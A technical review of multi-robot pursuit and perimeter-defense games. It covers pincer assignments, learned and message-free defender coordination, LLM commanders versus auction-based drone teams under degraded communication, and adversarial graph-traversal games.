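An intruder 5 metres out can beat the left defender only to points more than about 6.5 metres from that defender, and the right defender can reach all of those points before the intruder. The same holds with left and right exchanged. The intruder's best option is to head for the midpoint between the defenders, which it reaches in 6.25 seconds. If the defenders run towards each other, in what Shishika and Kumar call a pincer manoeuvre, they meet there in 5 seconds.

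After about 3.1 seconds of the pincer, the intruder is close enough to each defender's position that either defender could stop it alone. The other is then free to deal with a different intruder.

### From small games to an assignment

The simplest way to combine the small games is maximum matching. A planner lists the intruders that each defender can stop alone, then finds the largest set of defender–intruder pairs in which no defender or intruder appears twice. If it finds m pairs, the team will capture at least m intruders, whatever they do. A computer can find the matching quickly even for large teams, but the method leaves out pincers, in which two defenders together stop an intruder that neither could stop alone.

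Suppose intruders A and B are both halfway between the two defenders, with A 5 metres from the wall and B 10 metres from it. Neither defender can stop A alone, so the matching leaves A unassigned and sends one defender after B. Both defenders would do better to close in on A first. B stays within reach of both while they do this, and after about 3.1 seconds one defender can stop A and the other B.

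Shishika and colleagues build such combinations into their assignment:

1. At the start, the planner identifies the intruders that the team cannot stop and ignores them.
2. Throughout the game, it assigns a pair of defenders to each intruder that only a pincer can stop. A defender can belong to two pairs if both need it to move in the same direction.
3. It matches the remaining defenders with the remaining intruders, leaving out any that a pair will be able to handle after its pincer.

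The computing time is polynomial in the number of robots. An earlier method by two of the same researchers also used pincers but gave each defender at most one job at a time. It required solving an NP-hard problem, and with 30 or more intruders the search sometimes failed to finish. It could also miss good plans, including the one for A and B.

### When the two sides' guarantees meet

The intruders can also guarantee a minimum number of breaches by concentrating on a stretch of wall between two defenders. If the number of intruders that can reach this stretch before either of those two defenders can stop them exceeds the number of defenders already inside it, at least the difference will get through, because each defender inside can capture only one.

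For example, three defenders stand at 0, 10 and 20 metres along the wall, and two intruders are 5 metres from it, at 8 and 12 metres. Both intruders can reach the 10-metre mark in about 6.7 seconds, while the outer defenders need 10. Only the middle defender can get there in time, so at least one intruder can get in. The middle defender can always stop one of them, so the score is 1 if both sides play their best.

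In larger games, the intruders can split up over several separate stretches and add the results. If Q* is the best total they can guarantee this way, D* is the defenders' assignment strategy and A* is the intruders' strategy of splitting up, Shishika and colleagues prove that

Q(D*, any intruder strategy) ≤ Q* ≤ Q(any defender strategy, A*).

The right-hand inequality always holds. The left-hand one requires a condition on the starting positions. After the planner has set aside the intruders it cannot stop, the intruders in any stretch, counting those that only a pincer by the two outer defenders could stop, may outnumber the defenders inside it by at most one. When this condition holds, both strategies are optimal, and −Q* is the defenders' maxmin value if they count each intrusion as −1.

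This result covers reactive adversaries, since D* limits the score against every intruder strategy, including a best response. Like the three pursuers who mirrored or copied the evader's moves, the defenders don't need random numbers. They also don't need a central planner if every robot actually sees every position, because each can run the same program with the same tie-breaking rule and carry out its own part of the assignment.

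Maximum matching also bounds the number of intrusions against every intruder strategy, but its bound is weaker. Shishika and colleagues compared the two methods' bounds on a circular perimeter with 40 defenders and 39 equally fast intruders, using 10,000 random starting positions for each distance. When the intruders started a tenth of a radius from the perimeter, the better method's bound was about 20 intrusions, and matching's was about 15 higher for some starting positions. Intruders who knew that the defenders used matching could deliberately choose such a formation.

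The theory doesn't cover intruders who are faster than the defenders. Shishika and Kumar point out that such intruders can always win if a defender has to touch them to stop them. Defenders with a longer reach may still have a chance. *Multi-Defender Single-Attacker Perimeter Defense Game on a Cylinder* (2026) derives formulas for one special case that could help designers choose between adding defenders, making them faster and extending their reach.

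### When each defender picks the nearest intruder

Defenders who choose separately can fail even when the assignment is easy. Suppose the wall and speeds are the same, with defender 1 at 0 metres and defender 2 at 10 metres.

| | Position along the wall | Distance from the wall | Distance from defender 1 | Distance from defender 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder A | 4 m | 9 m | 9.8 m | 10.8 m |
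| Intruder B | 14 m | 11 m | 17.8 m | 11.7 m |

Both defenders can stop A, but only defender 2 can stop B. A central planner would send defender 1 after A and defender 2 after B, and the team would capture both. If each defender instead goes for the nearest intruder, both chase A. After about 2.7 seconds, defender 2 has gone too far to get back in time, and B gets in.

This wastes a guard, as in the three-target game, although here no defender has chosen at random. Defenders can avoid it by exchanging messages. In a consensus auction, for example, they bid for intruders and keep exchanging messages until they agree on who takes which one. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) uses language models to reach agreement.

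### Copying a central planner from local views

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Agent Perimeter Defense*, trained defenders to imitate a central planner that has full information and uses maximum matching. The defenders are drones that move over the surface of a dome, and the intruders run towards it on the ground at the same speed.

Each drone observes the positions of up to ten nearby intruders and three nearby teammates. A small neural network compresses this into a list of numbers, which the drone sends to neighbours within range. A graph neural network, which combines information along the links between neighbours, then merges the lists and outputs a probability for each of the ten intruders. The drone goes after the one with the highest probability. The drones don't announce their choices, so two can still pick the same intruder.

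Lee and colleagues generated 10 million examples of what a drone might see and trained the network on 60% of them to predict the expert's choice. They then ran games with equal numbers of defenders and intruders, with ten trials for each setting.

| Defenders and intruders | Share of intruders captured | Captures relative to the expert | Captures relative to the nearest-style rule |
|---|---|---|---|
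| 2 v 2 | 40% | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| 4 v 4 | 50% | 0.87 | 1.05 |
| 6 v 6 | 53% | 0.89 | 1.14 |
| 8 v 8 | 63% | 0.91 | 1.25 |
| 10 v 10 | 63% | 0.95 | 1.21 |
| 40 v 40 | 59% | Not run | 1.59 |
| 100 v 100 | 54% | Not run | 1.51 |

Under the nearest-style rule, each drone picks the intruder it can beat by the widest margin. This works fairly well in small teams but falls behind in larger ones, where there are more ways for drones to double up on the same intruder.

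With ten robots on each side, the team size it was trained on, the network captured only 5% fewer intruders than the expert. Lee and colleagues expect it to stay close to the expert in larger games, but the expert's matching took too much computation to run at that scale, so they could only compare the network with weaker rules. The expert does not use pincers, and a planner that did might beat the network by a wider margin.

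Each intruder in these games is paired with a defender and plays the best one-on-one strategy against it. The intruders do not look for situations in which the network makes mistakes, such as a formation that leads two defenders to choose the same target. The capture rates therefore measure how well the network copies the expert in ordinary games, and an opponent that had studied the network could do better. The expert's guarantee depends on every defender following the matching, so it does not carry over to the network.

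### Defending without messages

Vijay, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to coordinate defenders without any messages. Unlike in the earlier games, intruders arrive at random times throughout, and a defender can pursue another intruder immediately after a capture. Each defender sees intruders and teammates within a wide radius but pursues an intruder only if it is inside a smaller engagement region, whose radius is the defender's current distance to its nearest teammate.

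The defender considers only intruders in its region that it can reach in time, and prefers those that are close and about to get in. If there are none to consider, it returns to a home position, which gradually shifts towards the directions from which it has seen intruders arrive.

The rule solves the example with A and B. At the start, the defenders are 10 metres apart, so A is just inside defender 1's region and outside defender 2's. Defender 1 goes after A and defender 2 stays where it is. If B runs straight at the wall, it enters defender 2's region after about 8 seconds, which leaves enough time to catch it.

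Two defenders can still choose the same intruder. As they converge on it, the distance between them shrinks and so do their regions, until the intruder falls outside the region of the defender further away. That defender then looks for another target.

Vijay and colleagues tested CARE in simulation with three to six defenders, in 193 scenarios with 200 runs each. They compared it with a consensus auction and with adaptive partitioning, in which defenders divide the perimeter into sectors and agree on how to move the boundaries.

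| Method | Messages | Intruders captured |
|---|---|---|
| Auction | None | 62.2% |
| Auction | Bids exchanged across the team | 78.2% |
| Adaptive partitioning | Boundaries shared with neighbours | 77.5% |
| CARE | None | 78.7% |

When Vijay and colleagues let CARE's defenders announce their targets, the capture rate rose by only 0.04 percentage points. The auction's capture rate fell by 16 points without messages because the auction was designed to rely on them.

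The averages hide differences between conditions. CARE beat the full auction by 8.5 points when intruders arrived slowly, but trailed it by 1 to 2.3 points at every higher arrival rate. The auction was also 3.6 points ahead when most intruders came from the same direction. Against adaptive partitioning, CARE did 1.3 points worse with three defenders and 2.6 points better with six. No central planner was tested against the same intruders, so the results don't show how much performance any of these teams lost by decentralising.

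CARE's defenders can work without radio partly because their detection radius is four times the radius of the protected area, so every defender can always detect the exact position of every teammate. Vijay and colleagues did not test what happens when a defender loses sight of a teammate. They also flew two small defending drones against two intruding drones that followed scripted paths.

The simulated intruders do not react to the defenders either. Each follows a route fixed when it appears, usually straight towards the centre. In ten scenarios they zigzag or spiral, which lowered CARE's capture rate by 2.1 points and adaptive partitioning's by 5.6. These routes are harder to predict, but they are not chosen to exploit the rule.

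In the example with A and B, suppose B knows the rule and slants away from defender 2 instead of running straight in. Defender 1 has moved towards A, so the defenders are now closer together and defender 2's region has shrunk. B never enters that region, so defender 2 stays put while B reaches the wall. Defender 2 could have caught B by setting off within the first four seconds. On a closed perimeter, a third defender might be on that side, so B's approach would not always work.

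Intruders could also exploit the shifting home positions by sending a first wave from the east to draw the defenders' homes that way, then attacking from the west. CARE's capture rate of 78.7% does not reflect either trick.

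## A language-model commander against a team that bids

In the perimeter games described so far, either a formula or a specially trained network chose each defender's target. A large language model can also choose targets, without training for the task, if a program describes the situation to it in text. One model can plan for the whole team, or each robot can use its own.

*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) used one language model as a central commander. The model gave each of four defending robots a role, such as guarding the perimeter or intercepting an intruder, and a conventional controller on each robot worked out how to move. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh) compared a commander of this kind with two decentralised teams playing the same game.

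### Three teams in one game

Four drones defend a small region against two or four intruders for 40 simulated seconds. As in Shishika and colleagues' game, a defender that touches an intruder takes both out of play, but here the game ends in a breach as soon as one intruder enters the region.

Unlike the defenders in the earlier perimeter games, these drones cannot see the whole arena. The arena is 100 units across, and each drone sees a 60-degree wedge reaching 35 units. The intruders start about 90 units from the region. A defender can pursue an intruder it knows about, hold one of four stations around the region, or scout one of 16 parts of the arena.

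Every drone on both sides uses the same low-cost model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the teams update their tasks once a second. Ten times a second, a controller on each drone plans its movement for the next six seconds. The three teams choose their tasks in different ways:

- In the commander team, one defender's model assigns a task to every defender and sends the orders by radio. If the commander drops out, the remaining defender with the lowest number takes over.
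- In the auction team, each defender scores the tasks open to it, and the team settles conflicts through an auction.
- In the independent team, each defender scores its tasks in the same way and takes the one with the highest score.

Each intruder's model decides whether to attack or to evade a defender it knows about. The intruders share their sightings over a perfect network. The defenders play under five network conditions:

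- a perfect network;
- independent loss, where each link fails at random 30% of the time;
- burst loss, where links fail equally often on average but the failures come in runs;
- false reports, where one defender reports an intruder 10 units away from its true position;
- short radio range, where messages travel only 15 units and teammates have to relay them.

Ullah and colleagues ran each combination of team, number of intruders and network condition from 30 starting configurations, 900 games in total. All three teams faced the same starting positions and the same pattern of link failures.

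### How a defender sets its bids

In the auction and independent teams, a formula sets the bids and the language model adjusts them. The bid for a task is its value minus its cost. Pursuing a known intruder has a value of

1.2 + priority × urgency × opportunity.

Urgency rises as the intruder nears the region, and opportunity is higher if the defender can reach the intruder in time. The costs are for distance, leaving a useful station, changing tasks and the likely loss of the defender.

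In one recorded decision, the urgency was 0.78 and the defender had time to reach the intruder, so the pursuit was worth 1.98. Subtracting costs of 0.72 left a bid of 1.26. The defender's best alternative, staying at its station, had a bid of 0.34. The model could rate the intruder's priority as low, medium or high (0.5, 1 or 2), choose one of four preset weightings, and mark up to three preferred tasks for a bonus of 0.2 each, but it could not remove the pursuit from the list. It chose high priority and marked the pursuit as preferred, which raised the bid to 2.24.

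### How the auction settles a conflict

The auction team uses the consensus-based auction algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How (2009) introduced in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. Each robot keeps a table of the highest bid it knows of for each task and the robot that made it. Suppose two defenders know of intruders A and B and make these bids:

| | Bid for A | Bid for B |
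|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Defender 2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The auction then runs as follows:

1. Each defender picks its best task among those where it can beat the highest bid in its table. Both tables are empty, so both defenders pick A. Defender 1 records its own bid of 1.3 for A, and defender 2 records its own bid of 1.5.
2. They exchange tables and keep the higher bid for each task. Both tables now list defender 2 as the winner of A.
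3. Defender 1 sees that it has lost A and looks for its next-best task. Nobody has bid for B, so it records its own bid of 1.1.
4. They exchange tables again. The tables now agree, so defender 1 pursues B and defender 2 pursues A.

In the experiment, the defenders exchange tables every tenth of a second, and ties go to the defender with the lower number. A defender adopts the result once its table has stayed the same for three exchanges. A new auction starts every second.

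Because each robot keeps the larger of two bids, messages can arrive in any order, or more than once, without changing the result. If a message is lost but a later copy gets through, the loss only delays agreement. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* describes a version in which robots also forward updates from their teammates, so two robots that are out of range of each other can still agree through a third. Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the scores, the robots reach an assignment without conflicts.

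That assignment is not always the best. Suppose defender 1 bids 10 for A and 9 for B, while defender 2 bids 9 for A and 0 for B. The auction gives A to defender 1 and B to defender 2, for a total of 10, but swapping them would total 18. With two defenders and no negative bids, the auction always achieves at least half the best total, because its total includes the highest bid and the other assignment is the sum of two bids that are no higher. A central planner with the same bids could find the best assignment directly.

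### How often the intruders got in

The table gives the share of games with a breach, based on 60 games for each team and network condition.

| Network | Commander | Auction | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 25% | 15% | 23% |
| Independent loss | 23% | 17% | 25% |
| Burst loss | 35% | 15% | 32% |
| False reports | 37% | 20% | 27% |
| Short radio range | 43% | 13% | 35% |
| **All except false reports** | **32%** | **15%** | **29%** |

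Ullah and colleagues decided before running the games to compare the teams on the four conditions without false reports. The commander team's breach rate was 17 percentage points higher than the auction team's (95% confidence interval 9 to 24), and the independent team's was 14 points higher than the auction team's (6 to 22). The commander team's rate was 3 points higher than the independent team's, but the interval ran from −5 to +11, so the experiment does not show which of the two was better.

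Nearly all the auction team's advantage came from games with four intruders, where the breach rates were 53% for the commander, 23% for the auction and 54% for the independent team. With two intruders, the rates were 10%, 7% and 3% respectively. Four defenders can duplicate some of each other's work and still cover two intruders.

The time limit makes all three teams' defences look stronger than they were, because many games ended with intruders still alive and approaching. If every such game with four intruders had eventually led to a breach, the breach rates would have been 74% for the commander, 50% for the auction and 86% for the independent team. The auction team would still have done best, but its defence would have looked much weaker.

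The next table gives the change in each team's breach rate from the perfect network, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Network | Commander | Auction | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent loss | −2 (−16 to +13) | +2 (−13 to +17) | +2 (−11 to +14) |
| Burst loss | +10 (−6 to +26) | 0 (−15 to +15) | +8 (−6 to +23) |
| False reports | +12 (−4 to +27) | +5 (−6 to +16) | +3 (−14 to +21) |
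| Short radio range | +18 (+1 to +36) | −2 (−13 to +10) | +12 (−3 to +26) |

Of the twelve intervals, only the commander's under short radio range excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. A direct comparison supports that result, with the commander's rise 20 points larger than the auction team's (interval 2 to 38). Under false reports, the commander's rise was 7 points larger (−15 to +28). The evidence that a commander is harmed more than an auction team is therefore fairly good for short radio range but weak for false reports.

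### Duplicate pursuits, missing scouts and lost orders

The independent team's main problem was duplication. On a perfect network, two or more of its defenders were committed to the same task in 68% of once-a-second checks (1,288 of 1,896). The auction team had no duplicates in 2,035 checks.

The formula encourages duplication because, with its default weights, it scores pursuing a known intruder at 1.2 or more and holding a station at 0.55 at most. Every defender that hears of an intruder is therefore likely to bid highest on pursuing it. In one recorded game, all four independent defenders chased the same intruder. Over the four conditions without false reports, known intruders had no pursuer 42% of the time against the independent team and 13% of the time against the auction team. The two teams used the same model and formula, so this difference is good evidence for the value of the auction.

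The commander team rarely duplicated tasks and left known intruders without a pursuer only 14% of the time, but just 16 of the 39,077 tasks its model assigned were scouting for new intruders. Before the first sighting of an intruder, defenders in the other two teams spent about half their time scouting, while the commander's defenders almost always stayed at their stations. Intruders went unseen for 59% of their active time against the commander team and 41% against the auction team.

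The commander relies on its orders getting through, and at short radio range only 61% of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived. Its team was still better connected than the auction team. All the commander's defenders were linked, directly or through relays, in 61% of communication rounds, compared with 14% for the auction team, probably because the commander's defenders stayed closer to their stations. The auction team could cope with a broken network because a defender without contact still acted on its own bids.

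In one game with short radio range, the commander ordered a pursuit of an intruder, but the orders never arrived. The commander dropped out after 32.2 seconds, and a defender that had been out of radio contact took over. It began pursuing the intruder at 33.0 seconds, but the intruder entered the region at 34.1 seconds. The defender could have started sooner if its instructions had allowed it to act without an order.

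Short radio range also hurt the auction team's coordination. Duplicate commitments rose to 27% of checks, and known intruders had no pursuer 29% of the time. The team still suffered 8 breaches in 60 games, compared with 9 on the perfect network.

Bursts of lost messages are harder to deal with than scattered losses because the next few copies are likely to fail too. If each message fails independently with probability 0.3, five in a row fail with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. In the burst model, once a link has entered a bad spell, it stays there for the next round with probability 0.7, and messages sent in a bad spell fail with probability 0.9. Five failures in a row then have a probability of

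0.3 × (0.7 × 0.9)⁴ ≈ 4.7%.

A half-second delay could matter when an intruder is about to get in, but the rise in the commander's breach rate was too uncertain to show that it did.

It is less clear how false reports caused breaches. The commander accepted at least one in 55 of 60 games, but defenders in the auction team did so in 50. The commander uses its picture of the game to assign every defender, so one wrong position can affect the whole team. But only 7 of the commander team's 22 breaches involved the intruder whose position the reports had falsified.

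The test also left out the commander team's worst case, because the defender sending false reports was never the commander. An opponent who captured the commander could send every defender to the wrong place.

### A stronger model and more control over the bids

Ullah and colleagues also let the auction team's models set all 12 weights in the bid formula and multiply the value of pursuing each intruder by anything from 0 to 2. With the low-cost model, this raised the breach rate by 38 points (30 to 45), from 15% to 53%, which was 21 points (12 to 29) above the commander team's rate. After learning of an intruder, the models typically put more weight on pursuit and less on scouting and watching the approaches. Intruders went unseen for 53% of their active time, up from 41%.

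The commander team had a similar weakness, so the low-cost model appears to neglect scouting whenever the rules allow it. The formula prevented this under the original rules.

A stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, used the extra control much better. The table gives the number of breaches in 30 games with four intruders on a perfect network.

| Team | Low-cost model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | 14 | 8 |
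| Auction, limited control over bids | 7 | Not run |
| Auction, wide control over bids | 23 | 7 |

With the stronger model, the commander and auction teams did about equally well. The difference was 3 points, with an interval of −23 to +17, so either team could have a moderate advantage.

Under false reports, with two and four intruders combined, the stronger commander allowed 4 breaches in 60 games, compared with 22 for the low-cost commander, a drop of 30 percentage points (18 to 42). The low-cost auction team allowed 12 under the same condition. Better judgement can therefore make up for much of the damage, at least when the commander is honest. Ullah and colleagues did not test the stronger commander under burst loss or short radio range, where even a good plan might not reach the drones.

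In a small separate test, both models often ignored intruders whose pictures showed drones disguised as birds.

### A weak planner and a paused clock

The commander was a language model that planned from one defender's picture of the game, not the best possible central planner, so these results do not measure how much performance a team loses by decentralising. On a perfect network, a central computer could collect every defender's information and run the same auction, so the best central planner would do at least as well as the auction team. The commander's higher breach rate on that network must therefore come from how it planned, or from chance.

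The bid formula gave the auction team another advantage. Ullah and colleagues had chosen its default weights so that, in constructed situations, every known intruder got a pursuer and spare defenders went scouting. The commander's model received forecasts of interception and breach times but had to decide how to weigh them. A fairer test of centralisation would give a central computer the same formula, let it find the best assignment, and run it under the same network failures.

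The simulation also paused while the models generated their responses. A commander call typically took 2.0 seconds with the low-cost model and 5.7 seconds with the stronger one, but the game needed a new decision every second. At full speed, an intruder flying diagonally covers about 6 units in 2 seconds and 16 units in 5.7 seconds, and the longer distance is nearly half the range of a defender's sensor. Without the pauses, orders would often be out of date.

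Delays would affect all the teams, but perhaps auction teams less than those with a commander. When a model call fails, an auction defender uses the formula's default bids, and it could do the same while waiting for a slow answer. A commander's team would have to keep following its old orders. The researchers did not test this.

Other simplifications help the defenders. They always know exactly where their teammates are, even when the radio is down, and their sensors never make mistakes. Knowing teammates' positions probably helps the auction team most when radio range is short, because its defenders use those positions to judge which areas the team is already watching.

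The intruders reacted to the defenders they saw, but nobody trained them to exploit a particular team. They always used the low-cost model, even when they faced the stronger one, and chose to attack in 73% to 89% of their decisions. The breach rates are therefore not maxmin values.

Intruders might be able to exploit the auction team's bid formula. With all four defenders active and the default weights, pursuing a visible intruder 25 units away always beats holding a station, even if the intruder is not attacking. An intruder could therefore hover at that distance to draw a defender away from the region while the others attacked elsewhere. The auction would limit the damage by sending only one defender after the decoy, but that defender could still be the one needed to protect the region. A stronger model might recognise the decoy and ignore it, if it had enough control over the bids.

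### Teams that talk instead of bidding

Decentralised language-model teams have done badly in some tasks without an opponent. *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways of organising simulated robots that move or lift boxes. In the decentralised version, each robot had its own model, and the models exchanged messages in turn until one produced a plan for the team. The central version used a single model for all the robots. One hybrid started the decentralised discussion from a central plan, and the other let each robot check the central planner's instructions and send back objections.

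The table gives the share of 40 runs with GPT-4 that succeeded. Teams had 4 to 32 robots in the first two tasks and 4 to 10 in the others.

| Task | Dialogue only | Dialogue from a central plan | Central planner | Central planner with robots' feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving boxes between cells | 25% | 52.5% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Moving boxes, with possible collisions | 0% | 7.5% | 27.5% | 57.5% |
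| Warehouse transport | 0% | 5% | 15% | 62.5% |
| Lifting boxes together | 52.5% | 67.5% | 90% | 100% |

Dialogue alone did worst in every task. The robots often repeated what others had said or kept proposing the same action, and the useful information became harder to find as the conversation grew. In the lifting task, successful runs with dialogue used about 50 times as much text as those with a central planner. As teams grew, the central planner's success rate fell more steeply than that of the version with feedback. The robots' objections caught errors such as planned collisions.

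*COHERENT* (2024), a centralised system for robots of different types, similarly argues that dialogue prompts grow with the number of robots and rounds, which makes the models less reliable. However, *DynaHMRC* later reported better overall results than COHERENT with a decentralised design, in which each robot plans from its own observations and memory and the team holds only occasional discussions. *DynaHMRC* attributes part of the advantage to shorter prompts, since no single model has to process the whole team's situation.

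These findings are compatible with the auction team's success. In the dialogue-only version, the models had to settle disagreements, and the conversation could go on indefinitely. In the auction, the models influenced the bids, but a fixed rule decided who won, and the robots exchanged small tables instead of arguments. The independent team's results show that removing the conversation is not enough without such a rule.

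The successful hybrid in Chen, Arkin and colleagues' study suggests another design for teams facing an opponent. A central model could propose assignments while the radio works, each defender could object if the plan conflicts with what it sees, and an auction could take over when orders stop arriving. Ullah and colleagues did not test such a team.

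## Crossing terrain that an opponent can change

The ground in the perimeter games stayed the same, but an opponent can also change it, for example by destroying a bridge or felling trees across a road that the robots need. *Multi-Robot Coordination Induced in an Adversarial Graph-Traversal Game* (Berneburg, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a team of robots that must reach a goal with the lowest total risk, while the opponent tries to make that risk as high as possible.

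### State, actions and cost

The terrain is a graph whose nodes are places and whose edges are routes between them. It comes in several versions, which differ only in what each edge costs. The game has these parts:

- The state is (p, G, α), where p lists the robots' positions, G is the current version of the graph and α is the number of changes the opponent can still make.
- The team moves each robot along an edge. Some nodes also let a robot wait.
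- The opponent picks the version for the next step. Keeping the current one is free, and switching uses up one change. The model can rule out some switches, such as restoring a destroyed bridge.
- The team pays the sum of the costs of the edges its robots cross, at the current version's prices.

Both sides see the whole state and choose at the same time, so the robots know the weight of their next edge, but the opponent may change the weight of the edge after that. The game ends when every robot has reached the goal.

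The robots in this game cannot help one another directly. If the graph never changed, each would take its own best path and ignore the others. Coordination helps only because the opponent has to choose one version of the graph for all the robots.

### A matrix game at every state

Let V(s) be the expected cost of the rest of the game from state s when both sides play their best. If the team makes joint move a and the opponent picks version b, the game continues from a new state s′, and the expected total is

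Q(s, a, b) = C(s, a) + γ V(s′),

where C is the cost of the step and γ is a discount factor. At each state, these numbers form a table with a column for every joint move and a row for every version the opponent can choose. As with the two doors, a linear program finds the best mixed strategy for each side.

The table depends on V, which nobody knows at the start. Berneburg and colleagues find it by value iteration, a method that Lloyd Shapley published for such games in 1953:

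1. Guess V for every state.
2. Fill in the table at each state and solve the matrix game.
3. Use the results as the new guess, and repeat until the numbers settle.

When the opponent has no changes left, V is the length of the shortest path. These values make it possible to solve the game with one change left, then two, and so on.

The discount factor γ has to be below 1 to guarantee that the game has a value, but if it is too low, future costs count for so little that the robots might do best by never reaching the goal. Berneburg and colleagues prove that the robots reach the goal with probability 1 if γ is close enough to 1, and they use 1 − 10⁻⁹.

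A small invented example shows the method at one state. A robot stands at a fork. Either branch costs 4 to follow and ends in a final edge to the goal. One final edge always costs 16 and the other 2, and the opponent can swap them as often as it likes. Robots can wait for free but cannot turn back. If the robot covers the branch in one step, it must commit at the same moment as the opponent:

| | Robot goes left | Robot goes right |
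|---|---|---|
| Left edge costs 16 | 20 | 6 |
| Right edge costs 16 | 6 | 20 |

The robot and its opponent should each toss a coin, which gives the robot's path an average weight of 13. If the branch takes two steps, the opponent can see which way the robot went and raise the weight of its final edge before the robot crosses it. The path then has a weight of 20, and tossing a coin no longer helps.

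### Splitting up and crossing together

Berneburg and colleagues' own example has seven nodes and long branches. A single robot pays 20 there, while two robots pay an average of 13 each. The fork with two-step branches gives the same figures:

| Plan | Cost of the final edges | Average cost per robot |
|---|---|---|
| One robot | 16 | 20 |
| Two robots on the same branch | 16 + 16 | 20 |
| Two robots on different branches, one crossing before the other is ready | 16 + 16 | 20 |
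| Two robots on different branches, crossing together | 16 + 2 | 13 |

In the third plan, the opponent gives the first robot's edge a high cost, waits for the robot to cross, and then swaps the costs of the two edges. One branch of the published graph is shorter, so the robot that takes it waits at the last node until its teammate catches up. The opponent can see both robots, but it can't give both edges a high cost at once. Splitting up therefore brings the average cost back to that of a single robot whose choice is hidden.

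The gain was much smaller in a graph with ten nodes, three versions and five changes. Four robots paid 14.47 each on average and a single robot paid 15.25, a saving of about 5%. Both sides randomise in this game, so the course of play varies. In one run, with the goal at node 10, it went as follows:

| Step | Robots' positions | Version | Changes left | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
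| 1 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 5 | 18 |
| 2 | 6, 6, 2, 1 | 1 | 5 | 31 |
| 3 | 10, 10, 5, 1 | 2 | 4 | 38 |
| 4 | 10, 10, 10, 2 | 3 | 3 | 50 |
| 5 | 10, 10, 10, 6 | 3 | 3 | 54 |
| 6 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 3 | 3 | 62 |

Two robots went ahead while the third waited at the start for three steps, so the whole team never faced the same terrain conditions at the same time. The opponent finished with three terrain changes unused.

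Berneburg and colleagues generated 100 random graphs for each starting size from four to eight nodes. Each edge cost 2, 4 or 8, depending on the version. The average cost per robot fell as they added robots, and allowing the opponent more than about four changes hardly helped it. They compared the optimal strategy with a cautious one, which assumes that every later edge will have its highest cost. The cautious strategy is easy to compute and guarantees an upper limit on the cost, but it cost more on average, and extra robots did not improve it.

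A single planner controlled each of these teams, so the figures show the value of having more robots under central control but not what the teams would lose if each robot decided for itself.

### The whole team as one player

Berneburg and colleagues solve the game by treating the team as a single traveller on a joint state graph, an idea from *Team Coordination on Graphs with State-Dependent Edge Cost* (2023). Each node represents one arrangement of all the robots, and each edge represents one joint move. The traveller chooses randomly among joint moves, so the model automatically allows the robots' strategies to be correlated.

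Like the number of joint actions, the joint graph grows exponentially with the size of the team. With ten nodes, four robots have 10⁴ = 10,000 arrangements and ten robots have 10 billion. If the robots are interchangeable, only the number at each node matters, which leaves 715 and 92,378 arrangements. In the ten-node game, the state also includes which of three versions of the graph applies and a budget from zero to five. For four robots, that makes 715 × 3 × 6 = 12,870 states, and each round of value iteration requires solving a matrix game at nearly all of them.

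*Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (2026) describes the same obstacle in games between two teams, where solving a matrix game at every joint state becomes prohibitively slow. Its method precomputes exact solutions only for games between very small sub-teams.

Treating the team as a single traveller also assumes that, at every step, each robot's move can depend on where all its teammates are, which version of the graph is in force and how many changes the opponent has left.

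### What separate robots could take over

Part of the plan can be set in advance, with no planner running during the task. At the fork, one robot can be assigned the left branch and the other the right, with an agreed step at which both cross. Each then incurs a penalty of 13, and they exchange no messages. If they chose their branches by separate coin tosses instead, they would take the same branch half the time and incur 20 each, raising the average penalty to 16.5 per robot.

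Fixed orders are not enough when the best strategy is random. At step 1 of the run above, two robots are at node 1 and two at node 2. The optimal strategy draws one of three joint moves:

| Robots at node 1 | Robots at node 2 |
|---|---|
| Both wait | One goes to node 5, the other to node 6 |
| Both wait | Both go to node 6 |
| One waits, the other goes to node 2 | Both go to node 6 |

A robot never leaves node 1 on the same step that another heads for node 5. If the robots drew separately, they would sometimes make both moves at once, just as the two guards sometimes both went to t2. Berneburg and colleagues do not calculate how much worse the team would then do.

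The loss is easy to calculate in a smaller, invented example where one robot can cover another. A robot has to cross one of two bridges, and a teammate can cover one of them from its lookout. The opponent ambushes one bridge without seeing where the robots are. If the robot is ambushed, the team loses 10, or 5 if the teammate is covering that bridge.

| Team's plan | Expected cost against the worst ambush |
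|---|---|
| Always the same bridge, with cover | 5 |
| Separate draws | 3.33 |
| Joint draw | 2.5 |

With a joint draw, both robots go to the same bridge, chosen with equal probability. With separate draws, the best strategy is for the teammate to stay at one lookout while the other robot uses the corresponding bridge two times in three. A shared random seed would let the robots draw jointly.

A robot cannot learn from a seed about a change that only its teammate has seen. Suppose one robot at the fork finds its branch blocked and arrives a step late. Its teammate, unaware of the delay, crosses alone at the agreed time. The opponent can then charge both robots 16, which brings the average back to at least 20. Berneburg and colleagues assume that every robot knows the full state, and leave to future work the case where robots notice only nearby changes.

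*Heterogeneous Team Coordination on Partially Observable Graphs with Realistic Communication* (Zhou, Limbu and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the problem with limited sight but no active opponent. Each robot starts without a map, sees only the nearby graph, and merges its map with those of teammates in radio range. Robots in contact plan together and can cover one another, while a robot out of contact heads for its goal alone. Each robot also tries to stay near the teammate whose goal is closest to its own, in case they can help each other later.

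The tests used seven robots on random graphs of 20 nodes. Robots that always travelled alone consistently had high costs because they got trapped in dead ends. Coordination sometimes freed trapped robots, but when the robots ignored future chances to help each other, some runs still had very high costs. The study included no central planner with the full map, so it cannot show how much the robots' limited view worsened their results.

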